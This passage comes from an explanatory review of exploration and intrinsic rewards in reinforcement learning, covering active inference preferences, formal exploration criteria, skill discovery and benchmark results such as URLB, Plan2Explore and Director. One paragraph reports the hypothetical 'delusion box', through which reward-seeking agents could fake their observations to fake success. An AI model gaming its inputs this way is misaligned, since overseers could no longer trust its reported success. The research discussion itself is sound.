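so the mouse eats. If the preferences are 0.6 and 0.4, eating scores 0.51 and peeking 0.22, so the mouse peeks. In both cases it prefers food, and the tunnel holds the same information. Only the strength of the preference has changed. The mouse is indifferent when it prefers food by exactly two to one, because ln 2 is also 0.69.

Wei gives the general formula. If the preference prior is proportional to exp(λr), minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising

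reward + (1/λ) × information gain.

Suppose the seed has a reward of 1. If the preferences are 0.9 and 0.1, λ is about 2.2, so the peek is worth 0.32. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, λ is about 0.4, so the peek is worth 1.7.

This is the same arrangement as a curiosity bonus with weight β, except that the designer sets the weight indirectly, through the strength of the preferences, λ. The agent is distracted by information if λ is too small and has almost no curiosity if it is too large. The free energy principle does not fix λ for a particular mouse or robot. Wei notes that the right setting depends on the environment, since the total available reward has to outweigh the total information.

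### Treating success as already observed

Control as inference, a related method from reinforcement learning, also treats choosing an action as a probability problem. The agent assumes it has succeeded and works out which actions probably led to that success.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, explain how this works. The designer adds an imaginary observation, O, meaning "this step was optimal", and sets its probability to

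P(O|s,a) = exp[r(s,a)].

The rewards have to be zero or negative, so that no probability exceeds 1. Suppose tidying has a reward of 0 and leaving the room untidy has a reward of −2.2. The probabilities of success are then 1 and 0.11. If the robot starts out equally likely to take either action and treats success as observed, Bayes' rule gives tidying a probability of 1/1.11, or 0.9, and leaving the room untidy 0.1, which are the same probabilities as in the preference prior.

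The method can make a robot too optimistic. If the robot assumes that it carried a tall stack of plates without dropping any, and it may revise its beliefs about the world along with its choice of action, it will conclude that tall stacks are safe. Designers prevent this by fixing the model of the world and letting the robot infer only its actions.

Control as inference therefore keeps the forecast separate from the goal, whereas active inference builds the goal into the model that the agent uses for planning. According to Millidge and colleagues, this leads to different kinds of exploration. Active inference includes expected information gain in its objective, so the robot turns on the lamp to find the socks. Control as inference only encourages the robot to vary its actions at random.

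The difference between an expectation and a reward depends partly on how the designer sets up the problem. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from inference-based control with incomplete observations. Both methods represent the goal as a number attached to each outcome.

### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

If preferences are rewards on another scale, designing them should be difficult in the same ways as designing rewards. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested this on a three-by-three grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had four moves to reach the bottom right. Six of the 256 possible sequences of moves succeed, each with two moves right and two down. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what each move did.

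The researchers compared four preference priors. A hard preference put nearly all its probability on one tile, while a soft one spread some of it over nearby tiles. Each kind had either the same target at every step or a series of targets that marked out a route, which they called goal shaping. They trained ten agents with each prior for 200 episodes.

All agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft, shaped preferences took longer and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, the share of agents reaching the goal dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60 percent in most episodes. Among these agents, those with soft preferences did slightly better than those with hard ones.

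The shaped agents settled on one route and learned less about the grid, while the others discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might therefore cope better if something blocked a path, though they didn't test this. Potential-based reward shaping, by comparison, would have left all six routes equally good.

The unshaped agents also showed an unexpected weakness in the risk term. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each other tile 0.01. An agent that is certain of being on a wrong tile has a risk of 4.61 nats for that step. An agent with no idea where it will be has a risk of only 1.91 nats, because its spread-out forecast includes some chance of the goal. A successful route crosses three wrong tiles before it reaches the goal, for a total risk of 13.9 nats. Four steps of complete uncertainty add up to only 7.6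 nats, so an unfamiliar plan can score better than one the agent knows will work.

This effect led agents to rate some failing plans above successful ones. It encouraged them to explore unfamiliar moves, but it also made them succeed less often. They avoided further failures because they chose each move by adding up the support from all plans that recommended it, instead of following the single top-rated plan.

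In a nine-tile grid, the choice of preference prior matters a great deal, even when the rest of the agent stays the same. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function. The grid is too small to show how well active inference works in a house.

### Dropping preferences altogether

Furutanpey and Dustdar remove the preferences. Their agent, PRIME, has a uniform preference prior, so pragmatic value is the same for every plan and no longer affects the choice. What remains is information gain about the rules of the environment, w, to which they add a penalty for unpredictable results:

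U(s,a) = I(s′; w | s,a) − λH(s′ | w,s,a).

λ is set to 0.5. While the rules are unknown, the first term drives the agent to explore. Once the agent has learned them, only the second term remains, and it favours actions with predictable results. One objective is meant to produce both behaviours without a switch between them.

PRIME was tested on two ten-by-ten grids with the same settings. In Butterflies, the agent could catch randomly moving butterflies. In Maze, it could find the exit of a fixed maze. The scores below are averages over 15 runs, and the maze column gives the highest success rate during training.

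| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Model disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did reasonably well at both tasks, while SMiRL failed in the maze and, in the butterfly task, the disagreement agent did worse than random movement. But random network distillation, an older novelty signal, also managed both tasks and did better than PRIME in the maze.

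PRIME had no preference for catching butterflies, and its success with them also depended partly on its designers, who included the number still alive in the description of each situation. In practice, the agent's curiosity came almost entirely from counting how often it had met each situation, so it was drawn to catching butterflies because each catch put it in a new situation.

By the end of training in the maze, PRIME's success rate had fallen from 79 percent to 4 percent. The other agents without a task reward also declined, while the agent trained on the task reward kept a perfect success rate in 14 of 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar had predicted the decline, because an agent that knows the maze and has no preferences has no reason to go to the exit. They recommend saving the agent at its peak and adapting it with a task reward, or using PRIME's signal as a bonus. PRIME removes the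 reward from active inference, but this also leaves the agent without a lasting goal.

### What a preference prior adds to a reward

Much of the vocabulary of active inference has a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning.

| Active inference | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- |
| Log preference, ln C(o) | Reward, r(o), up to a constant |
| Hard preference | Sparse reward |
| Soft preference | Dense reward |
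| Goal shaping | Reward shaping |
| 1/λ, from the strength of preferences | Weight on a curiosity bonus |

The correspondence is incomplete because an agent can use a preference prior as a distribution to match. Suppose a family wants its cooking robot to serve fish on half the evenings and vegetables on the other half. A fixed reward that values the two meals equally is the same for fish every night as for an even mixture. But with a preference of 0.5 for each meal, the risk term is 1 bit for fish every night and zero for an even mixture.

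Whether the robot takes advantage of this depends on how it selects plans. Some active inference agents choose a plan at random, with probability proportional to exp(−G), so the robot would serve each meal about half the time. Others always choose the top-rated plan, and since fish and vegetables tie, the robot could serve the same one every night. But random selection would also lead to some untidy evenings, as matching a distribution does.

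An agent can also learn its preferences, since they are probabilities that it can update like its other beliefs. This is convenient, but what the agent learns depends on its evidence. If a robot sets its preferences by counting what it sees, and the floor is untidy on 90 days out of 100, it will come to prefer an untidy floor by nine to one. To learn that the owner wants the floor tidy, it needs evidence about the owner, such as how she reacts to the mess.

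## Can any one exploration signal be best in every environment?

Every exploration signal described so far misleads the robot in some environment, but these failures don't rule out a better signal. To rule that out, we need a definition of good exploration that doesn't already favour one of the signals. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proposes such a definition, which compares agents by how well each could reconstruct what the other would have seen.

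### The alarm machine

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. If it inspects, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on and shows a digit in a random colour, and the digit depends on which button the agent presses. The agent already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing about the machine by playing. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

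An agent that inspected can simulate a record of playing. It chooses imaginary button presses, picks colours by tossing a coin, and copies the alarm signal from its own record. The simulated record has exactly the same probability distribution as a real player's.

A player cannot do the reverse and work out what inspection would have shown. If it has heard nothing for 1,000 steps, its record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any rule for guessing what inspection would have shown therefore makes the same guesses in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

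The general definition uses a decoder, a rule that turns one agent's record into an imitation of another's. The decoder may use random numbers, but it has to work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. The error of the best decoder is

δ = min over decoders, max over worlds, of TV(imitation, real record),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. One policy explores at least as well as another if, by running for long enough, it can bring δ as close to zero as one likes for any finite stretch of the other's experience. It explores strictly better if the reverse is false. A policy that inspects the alarm machine with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2 in imitating inspection, however long it runs.

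This definition has a practical justification from statistics. If one agent can imitate another's record, it can do about as well in any later decision based on that record, losing at most δ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But this covers only decisions that depend on knowledge. If somebody later wants the display to show a particular digit, the inspecting agent can't help, because its display is dark.

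### Why counts, surprise and empowerment favour play

An agent that inspects sees almost only blanks, so a 1/√N count bonus on its observations gives it a total of only about 200 over 10,000 steps. An agent that keeps pressing the same play button regularly sees three different observations and receives about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

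At startup, inspecting and playing yield equal surprise. Inspecting yields 1 bit from the answer and 1 bit from the answer's random colour. Playing also yields 2 bits, from a random digit and a random colour. After that, each look at the active display yields another bit from its colour, while the dark display yields none. A surprise maximiser therefore always plays, whatever its discount rate.

Empowerment also ranks the player above the inspecting agent, but for a different reason. The player can choose the digit, which gives it 1 bit of influence whenever it looks at the display, and the inspecting agent has no such influence. Measuring empowerment over more steps doesn't change this ranking.

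These proofs apply to policies that maximise each signal exactly, so better training would bring an agent closer to skipping the inspection. A partly trained agent might inspect by accident, and one that could restart the machine many times during training might try both modes. The example also depends on the choice being permanent. If the agent could inspect the machine and then turn the display back on, it would lose almost nothing by inspecting.

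### Three smaller environments

Viteri and colleagues use separate environments for three other objectives. In each environment, an agent can learn an unknown bit only through its first action.

For the maximum occupancy principle, the agent can either read the bit or move to one of two states at random. With both entropies weighted equally, the random move is twice as attractive because it has two possible results instead of one, so the best policy reads the bit only a third of the time.

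State entropy does worse, because an agent that maximises it never reads the bit. In any given world, reading the bit always leads to the same state, while a random move spreads the agent's visits evenly over two states.

DIAYN learns two skills in an environment with three destinations, one of which reveals the bit. The skills must go to different destinations to be distinguishable, so at most one can read the bit. The objective is also fully satisfied if the skills go to the other two destinations and neither reads it.

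All these environments are tailor-made, and the principles behind the signals were proposed for other purposes. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, for instance, offered theirs as an account of varied behaviour, and the examples don't count against that account. But one counterexample is enough to show that a signal isn't the best for exploration in every environment.

They also show the limits of an earlier uniqueness result. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) starts from the requirement that an intrinsic reward depend on the agent's information but not on how the agent represents it. Only one family of rewards meets the paper's conditions, and all its members depend on how often the agent visits each state. State entropy belongs to this family, yet an agent that maximizes it never reads the bit. A signal can therefore lead to poor exploration even if it is the only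 one that satisfies a set of reasonable mathematical conditions.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

Rewards for changes in belief do better. Orseau (2011) introduced their ideal case, the knowledge-seeking agent, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. This agent needs no teacher, and its only goal is to explore its world. It resembles AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises reward.

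In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) extended the idea to environments that involve chance. Their agent starts with a list of possible environments, which can include every computable one, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then maximises its expected information gain about which one it is in. They prove that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It also ignores noise and avoids traps it could never escape. An earlier version maximised the entropy of its observations instead. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both versions eventually behave optimally in any computable environment without chance, but noise distracts the earlier one.

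Another advantage of knowledge-seeking is that it gives an agent no reason to fake its observations, because made-up observations contain no information about the world. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. Agents that seek reward, a goal or correct predictions can use the box to fake success, while a knowledge-seeking agent behaves as intended.

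Nobody can build the full version because it would require an impossible computation over all programs. Like any agent whose only objective is to learn, it would also have no reason to do a task such as tidying a floor. It could learn without a teacher, but there would be no way to assign it tasks.

### When information gain rewards every improvement

On the alarm machine, information gain favours inspection for any finite period and any discount rate below 1. So does the Brier reward, which sums the squared changes in the probability the agent assigns to each world.

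The advantage disappears if the agent instead maximises its total reward over unlimited time, with no discount. Suppose it starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that the alarm never rings, a 25 percent chance that it rings at the first opportunity, 12.5 percent at the second, and so on. This is 2 bits of uncertainty. A player that hears nothing at the first ten opportunities puts the chance of a later ring at about 0.1 percent, and this chance keeps shrinking. The player eventually gains the full 2 bits, the same total as an inspecting agent.

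The tie arises because information gain is an average over worlds, and long delays have very little weight in it. The criterion depends on the worst world, and after any finite wait, there is still a world where the alarm has yet to ring. The proof by Orseau and colleagues is about predicting, in each world separately, what could still happen from the agent's present position. The criterion also includes opportunities the agent has already lost, such as the inspection it skipped at startup.

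This problem doesn't arise when the number of possible worlds is finite. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain then rises with every strict improvement in exploration, as long as the agent starts by giving each world a nonzero probability and doesn't discount future gains. The same holds for the total Brier reward and for any other total equal to the increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

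Discounting can undo this. With γ = 0.9, two bits that arrive ten steps from now count as only about 0.7 bits, so the agent takes one bit now, even if that means never getting the second.

With infinitely many worlds, their proof for information gain also requires the agent's initial uncertainty to be finite and the set of worlds to be compact, which means roughly that it includes the limits of its own sequences. The alarm machine's set of worlds isn't compact. As the delay grows, the worlds approach one in which inspection indicates that an alarm will sound but it never does, and the set doesn't include this world.

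The formula used to measure a change in belief also matters. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted totals, where q is the probability of each world before an observation and p is its probability afterward.

| Reward for each observation | All four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
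| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain, Σ p log₂(p/q) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier, Σ (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger, Σ (√p − √q)² | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute, Σ \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards, which Orseau and colleagues had studied, favour learning in small steps. For example, an agent gets an absolute reward of 1 each time an observation rules out half the remaining worlds, so it gets more in total by ruling them out gradually. On average, total information gain and total Brier reward depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs, so the agent can't increase either by reaching the same beliefs in more steps.

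Compression progress, Schmidhuber's reward for shortening a record, has a different weakness. Suppose a machine has two buttons. One shows an unknown bit about the world, the other shows a random bit, and whichever bit appears stays on the display. The two kinds of record look alike, so a compressor fixed before the buttons are assigned gives both records the same score on average. For at least one assignment of the buttons, an agent can therefore get the highest possible score by pressing the uninformative one.

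### Choices that exploration can't settle

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in any set of worlds. They list enough finite experiments to approximate every experiment an agent could carry out, find the policy's eventual error δⱼ in imitating each, and take a weighted sum:

J = 1 − Σ wⱼδⱼ,

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. In one sense, this answers the question in the section's title. No policy with the highest score is strictly worse than another, in any environment.

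But somebody has to choose the weights, and sometimes that choice determines what the agent learns. Suppose a robot has two boxes, and opening either one permanently seals the other. One box shows where the socks belong and the other shows where the plates belong. A robot that opens the sock box with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2 about the socks and s/2 about the plates. Reducing one error increases the other, so no policy explores strictly better than any other. The right choice depends on whether the robot's task will be to put away socks or plates.

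The score is also impossible to compute in general. A policy could run some computer program a little further at each step and look at an unknown bit only if the program finishes. Its score should be high if the program finishes and low otherwise. A method that could score all such policies would therefore reveal which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. A useful score may still be computable in restricted settings.

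### Twenty-two small planning problems

To see how much these differences matter over a few steps, Viteri and colleagues calculated policies for 22 sets of four or eight possible worlds. Besides the familiar signals, they tried two objectives that directly minimise the error in imitating other policies, either on average or in the worst case. They then checked whether new, longer policies could imitate, with an error of at most 0.02, all the three-step policies that the methods had selected.

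| Objective | Successes with four steps | Successes with five steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain | 5 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Brier | 6 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Count bonus | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Random actions | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |
| Average imitation error | 4 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Largest imitation error | 4 of 22 | 16 of 22 |

The direct objectives did best with five steps, but the Brier reward did best with four. In another test, three-step policies had to imitate the hardest of 32,768 four-step policies. Minimising the average error beat the Brier reward in 18 of the 22 cases and lost in two. However, the researchers designed these comparisons after seeing the cases. In an earlier benchmark of ten cases, a similar direct objective never beat the Brier reward and lost to it five times.

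In 21 of 22 pairs of policies matched for how much they changed the agent's beliefs, neither policy could imitate the other. The criterion doesn't rank the policies in such pairs, because each learns something the other misses.

A combination of signals may still be good enough in practice. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated six signals in many small environments and found that their ranking depended on the environment and the measure of success. Information gain was usually best for finding every state and learning an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. An agent that sought both was always close to the best on all three measures.

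### Preparing for an unknown reward

Exploration can also prepare an agent for a task that nobody has set yet. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied how well skill discovery does this. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state, with later time discounted. The achievable points form a many-sided solid. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies lies at a corner of the solid, and every corner is best for some such reward.

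Skill discovery methods like DIAYN pick corners that are as far as possible from the average of the chosen skills, so each skill is the best policy for some task. But there are normally no more distinct skills than states, and adding more only produces duplicates. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With four states and five actions, that normally means at most four distinct skills for up to 625 corners. A robot that responds to each new task by choosing its best existing skill will therefore do badly on many tasks.

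The skills are more useful as a starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues suppose that the robot begins with some distribution of visits, ρ, and changes it to ρ′ once it learns the reward. Its total cost is

(highest possible reward − reward from ρ′) + D(ρ′‖ρ),

where the KL divergence D is the price of adapting. They prove that the best starting point for the worst possible reward is the average distribution of the skills.

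If a robot can spend all its time in any one of three rooms, skill discovery gives it one skill per room, and on average it spends a third of its time in each. Spending all its time in any one room is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits away from that average. If the robot instead started by spending half its time in the first room and a quarter in each of the other two, spending all its time in either of those two would be 2 bits away.

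This is a real justification for skill discovery, but it assumes an idealised kind of adaptation, in which the robot directly adjusts how often it visits each room without collecting data or working out which movements would produce the change. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of learning somewhat unrealistic. Their limit on the number of skills also applies only to methods based on mutual information. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang et al., 2024) proposes an algorithm that uses a different measure of distance and can, in theory, discover every starting policy that might be optimal.

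Preparing for the worst possible reward is only one aim. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, considers the average reward over a range of later tasks, for an agent that must act as soon as it learns its task. The best preparation then depends on which tasks the designer expects. VISR, which combines skill discovery with learned features of states, is almost optimal if the reward in each state is random and unrelated to the reward in any other. However, preparing only for such rewards can leave the agent with unexpectedly narrow features.

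Ollivier suggests preparing for a mixture of very general reward patterns, including smooth ones and ones with a few scattered goals. He argues that the agent would still learn useful features because these also depend on how the environment works. This is sensible when nothing is known about the tasks. But the designer of a household robot knows, for example, that people will ask for socks in the basket far more often than for socks in the oven. Using that knowledge would improve the robot's preparation, but it would also introduce people's preferences into a phase that was meant to exclude them.

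## How well do agents trained without task rewards perform?

An agent trained without task rewards has no task to be scored on, so researchers test it on something it wasn't trained to do. The oldest approach is to let it explore a game and count the points it scores. More recently, researchers have let the agent explore first, then given it a task and measured how much the exploration helped.

### Playing games without seeing the score

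In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone and used the game score only to evaluate them. They also hid the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will score highly without any other reward.

The curious agents beat random play in 70 to 75 percent of the 48 Atari games, depending on the features they used. Random play is a weak baseline, and the agents failed to beat it in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. But in Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curiosity controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

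Burda and colleagues suspect that these scores depend heavily on how designers lay out game levels, because progress in a game keeps giving the agent something new to see. Homes aren't designed this way, and a robot sees something new whether it fills a laundry basket or empties it, so curiosity wouldn't necessarily lead it to tidy up.

Curiosity also helped when added to a task reward. In a nine-room maze that rewarded agents only for reaching the last room, agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and let the agent change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, as expected from the noisy-TV problem, although some runs eventually succeeded.

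In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) trained some agents with a task reward, some with an intrinsic signal, and some with both. The table shows the average task reward per step over 100 million frames of each Atari game. The novelty signal is random network distillation.

| Game | Random actions | Novelty only | Task reward only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
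| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.074 |
| Seaquest | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0.22 | 0.0003 | 4.24 |

Novelty alone was enough for an agent to learn Breakout, but in Seaquest an agent trained this way did no better than one acting at random. Montezuma's Revenge requires long-term planning, and an agent trained only on the task reward hardly ever found any reward to learn from. An agent trained on novelty alone found some, but one trained on both signals earned about 20 times as much, because novelty led it to the reward and the task reward reinforced going back.

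### Exploring first, learning the task later

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test for reward-free pretraining. An agent first explores with one of three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm) for up to 2 million steps without a task. It then has 100,000 steps to learn a task, such as running or reaching for a point, from an ordinary reward. Its score is a percentage of what a conventional agent achieves after 2 million steps of training on that task.

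The best of the eight intrinsic objectives tested scored between 40 and 70 percent. When the agents received exact joint positions, most objectives did little better than no pretraining. When the agents had to learn from images, most scores fell by 20 to 50 percent. Skill-discovery methods did worse overall than methods based on curiosity or state entropy.

The most worrying result was that in nine of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer during pretraining either made no difference or made the agent worse at learning its task. Reward-free experience is attractive because an agent can collect it without supervision, but that is little use if more of it doesn't help the agent.

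Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, traced much of the problem to the original agents keeping a policy and estimates of each state's value, both trained to maximise an intrinsic reward that no longer applied. A world model is easier to reuse because a leg moves the same way whether the agent is exploring or running a race.

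| Agent, learning from images | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No pretraining, no world model | 18% |
| No pretraining, with a world model | 28% |
| Model disagreement, no world model | 39% |
| Plan2Explore, with a world model | 77% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' agent | 94% |

Part of the improvement over Plan2Explore came from how the agent switched to its task. It always discarded its old value estimates, and it kept its exploration policy only for tasks with dense rewards, since continuing to wander can make a single target harder to find. It also used the world model to plan ahead while acting. These changes raised Plan2Explore's score from 77 to 89 percent, and a different exploration signal accounted for the rest of the improvement.

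Within about a year, agents had nearly solved the benchmark. This is good evidence that an agent can learn how its body works before it has a task. But no single exploration signal was best for all bodies. Random actions and skill discovery worked better for the robot arm, while curiosity and state entropy worked better for walking and running. In every case, the agent still learned its final behaviour from a task reward.

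### Plan2Explore and Director

Plan2Explore comes closest to a working version of the exploring half of a universal agent. After it explored, Sekar and colleagues gave it a reward function for a task. The agent used this function to label its stored experience, learned to predict the reward, and practised the task entirely inside its learned model of the environment. It then had to perform the task without further practice in the environment itself.

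Across 20 control tasks, using only camera images as input, Plan2Explore did almost as well as Dreamer, which received task rewards throughout. Exploring without a task had a clear advantage when the task changed. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its experience to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction. On these new tasks, Dreamer did about as badly as an agent that had explored at random. Plan2Explore's experience was sufficient to train policies for all four tasks.

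This is a strong argument for collecting general experience. Plan2Explore reduces how much an agent must practise each task, but a person still had to specify each of the four tasks by writing a reward function.

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, which adds a way of pursuing goals by dividing the agent into two policies, a manager and a worker. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a state in the agent's world model as the worker's goal. The worker earns a reward only for making the current state resemble that goal. The formula for this reward is the same in every environment, so the worker needs no separate reward function for walking, mining or opening a door.

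Most of the manager's reward comes from the task. The manager also receives a novelty bonus, with a tenth of the weight, based on how badly a neural network reconstructs the current state. Without novel goals, the worker might keep returning to the states it has practised reaching most often.

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a four-legged robot in four mazes. The robot saw the maze through its own camera, controlled each joint directly, and earned a reward only while touching an object at the goal. Director solved all four mazes, while Dreamer, which has no manager, solved only the smallest. They also gave Plan2Explore the task reward as well as its exploration signal, in the same proportions as Director, but its movements were so chaotic that the robot often flipped over.

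In another test, the agent had to step on several coloured pads in the right order, with no reward until the sequence was complete. Plan2Explore had some success with four pads, struggled with five and failed with six. Director learned every version.

Director also worked on more ordinary problems, including Atari games, although its worker received no task reward. It performed slightly worse than Dreamer overall until the researchers gave the worker some task reward too. In Crafter, a simple survival game, the manager's goals included higher counts of wood and stone, and a cave or small island to hide in at night.

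Plan2Explore and Director come close to the design Hafner wants, in which general objectives drive exploration and skill learning, and a separate preference specifies the task. They still need that preference. A robot built like Director could learn to put a sock almost anywhere its manager selected, but it would need a task preference for the manager to select the basket in particular.

### Twenty-four objectives in one agent

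In 2026, Keller and colleagues published a comparison of 24 objectives, three times as many as the original benchmark. They built each into the same agent, based on DreamerV3, which makes the comparison fairer because earlier methods often differed in their learning algorithms as well as their rewards. Nine of the objectives were forms of curiosity, such as prediction error and model disagreement. Four rewarded state entropy. The other 11, which they call competency objectives, rewarded empowerment or skills.

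Each agent had one policy for exploring and another for the task. The exploring policy received only the intrinsic reward, and its experience trained the world model. A separate component learned to predict the task reward from the same experience. The task policy collected no experience in the environment and instead trained in the world model's simulations to maximise the predicted reward. A high score therefore means that curiosity led the agent to useful data, but the agent still needed the task reward to learn the task.

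The first test covered 25 control tasks in which the agent sensed its joints directly. After 1 million steps of exploration, many of the 24 objectives led to task policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task from the start. Three curiosity methods performed about equally well: model disagreement, a more elaborate measure of information gain, and Never Give Up.

The second test was Craftax, where the agent explored from images for 5 million steps. The best combination of objective and world model reached 51 percent of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error did unusually well, while many entropy and competency methods gave no benefit.

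Pretrained agents could still come close to task-trained ones when the walker used a camera instead of joint sensors, so images alone don't explain the drop. Keller and colleagues think the cause is Craftax itself, where an agent has to remember what it has collected and combine many actions to make a tool.

Curiosity was the strongest family of objectives overall. The researchers ranked the objectives in six settings and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. They then averaged the scores of the four best objectives in each family, using the version of the world model that suited each family best. Curiosity scored 83, state entropy 65 and competency 53. These scores reflect only relative position, and they aren't an independent test because the researchers used the same results to choose the four objectives and to score them.

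The choice of world model also affected performance. DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing what it observes, worked best for most methods using images. Two alternatives learn more compact descriptions without reconstructing the image. One of them did particularly well with joint sensors, and in Craftax the competency methods performed better with either alternative than with DreamerV3. How well an intrinsic objective performs therefore depends on the rest of the agent.

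### Using the same experience for new tasks

Keller and colleagues next checked whether experience from one setting would help with several tasks. The walker explored for 1 million steps in an environment meant for standing, and the researchers used that experience to train policies for standing, walking and running. For comparison, they did the same with the experience of an agent trained only to stand.

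Many curious agents collected more useful experience for walking and running than the agent trained to stand did, because an agent that stands well rarely finds out what happens when it leans too far forward. This agrees with the cheetah experiment. Competency methods did much worse when the walker had to rely on images.

Results were more uneven in a simulated kitchen, where agents explored for a million steps by controlling a robot arm in a scene with a kettle, a microwave, cabinets and other objects. With random network distillation, the arm succeeded at the microwave task every time. None of the 24 objectives led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only one, a state-entropy method called Proto-RL, led to any success with the bottom burner, in 20 percent of attempts.

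The researchers also let agents practise their new tasks. They kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy with an untrained one, so that any advantage had to come from what the agent knew about its environment. From then on, the task reward could also change the world model.

In Craftax, an agent pretrained with Never Give Up reached a score of 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice. An agent that started from scratch reached 5.9 in the same number of steps and needed about 3.1 million to match the pretrained agent. Keller and colleagues describe this as a sixfold improvement in efficiency.

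That figure leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. Including them, the pretrained agent used 5.5 million steps to learn what the other agent learned in 3.1 million, so pretraining for a single task would have wasted 2.4 million steps. If a second task in the same world benefited equally, the totals would be 6 million steps with pretraining and 6.2 million without. Pretraining therefore starts to save steps at about two tasks, and the savings grow with every further task. It could be worthwhile for even fewer tasks if task rewards were hard to obtain, for example because a person had to provide them.

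The table shows how much several objectives improved learning with practice, averaged over nine combinations of environment and world model. Each number is the gain over starting from scratch, in percentage points of the task-trained agent's score.

| Objective | Average gain |
| --- | --- |
| Proto-RL, a state-entropy method | 25.8 |
| Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| Random network distillation | 20.1 |
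| Model disagreement | 19.8 |
| Plain prediction error | 17.7 |
| Prediction error with specially learned features | 12.8 |
| APT, another state-entropy method | −1.7 |

The performance gap between Proto-RL and APT is larger than the gaps among the curiosity methods, even though both reward visits to rare states, so how a method measures its objective can matter more than which objective it has. Added complexity did not always help. Plain prediction error, which used the world model's existing features, beat a version that learned its own. Never Give Up, which adds a short-term memory to random network distillation, did benefit from the addition.

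### When more imagination makes an agent worse

Practising in imagination uses no environment steps. Keller and colleagues tried 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 training updates in a fixed world model before the agent practised in the environment itself.

More imagination improved both the first attempt and the later learning of the walker using images. In Craftax, increasing the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the agent's first attempt but slowed its later learning. With 500,000 updates, the first attempt was no better and later learning was much worse.

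The likely explanation is that the world model was accurate only for familiar parts of the game. If it had learned a lot about gathering wood but almost nothing about mining iron, extra practice would strengthen the agent's habit of gathering wood and make it less likely to try the actions that lead to iron. This is a particular problem for reward-free pretraining, which relies on turning a large store of earlier experience into skill with little further contact with the environment.

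### The search for diamonds

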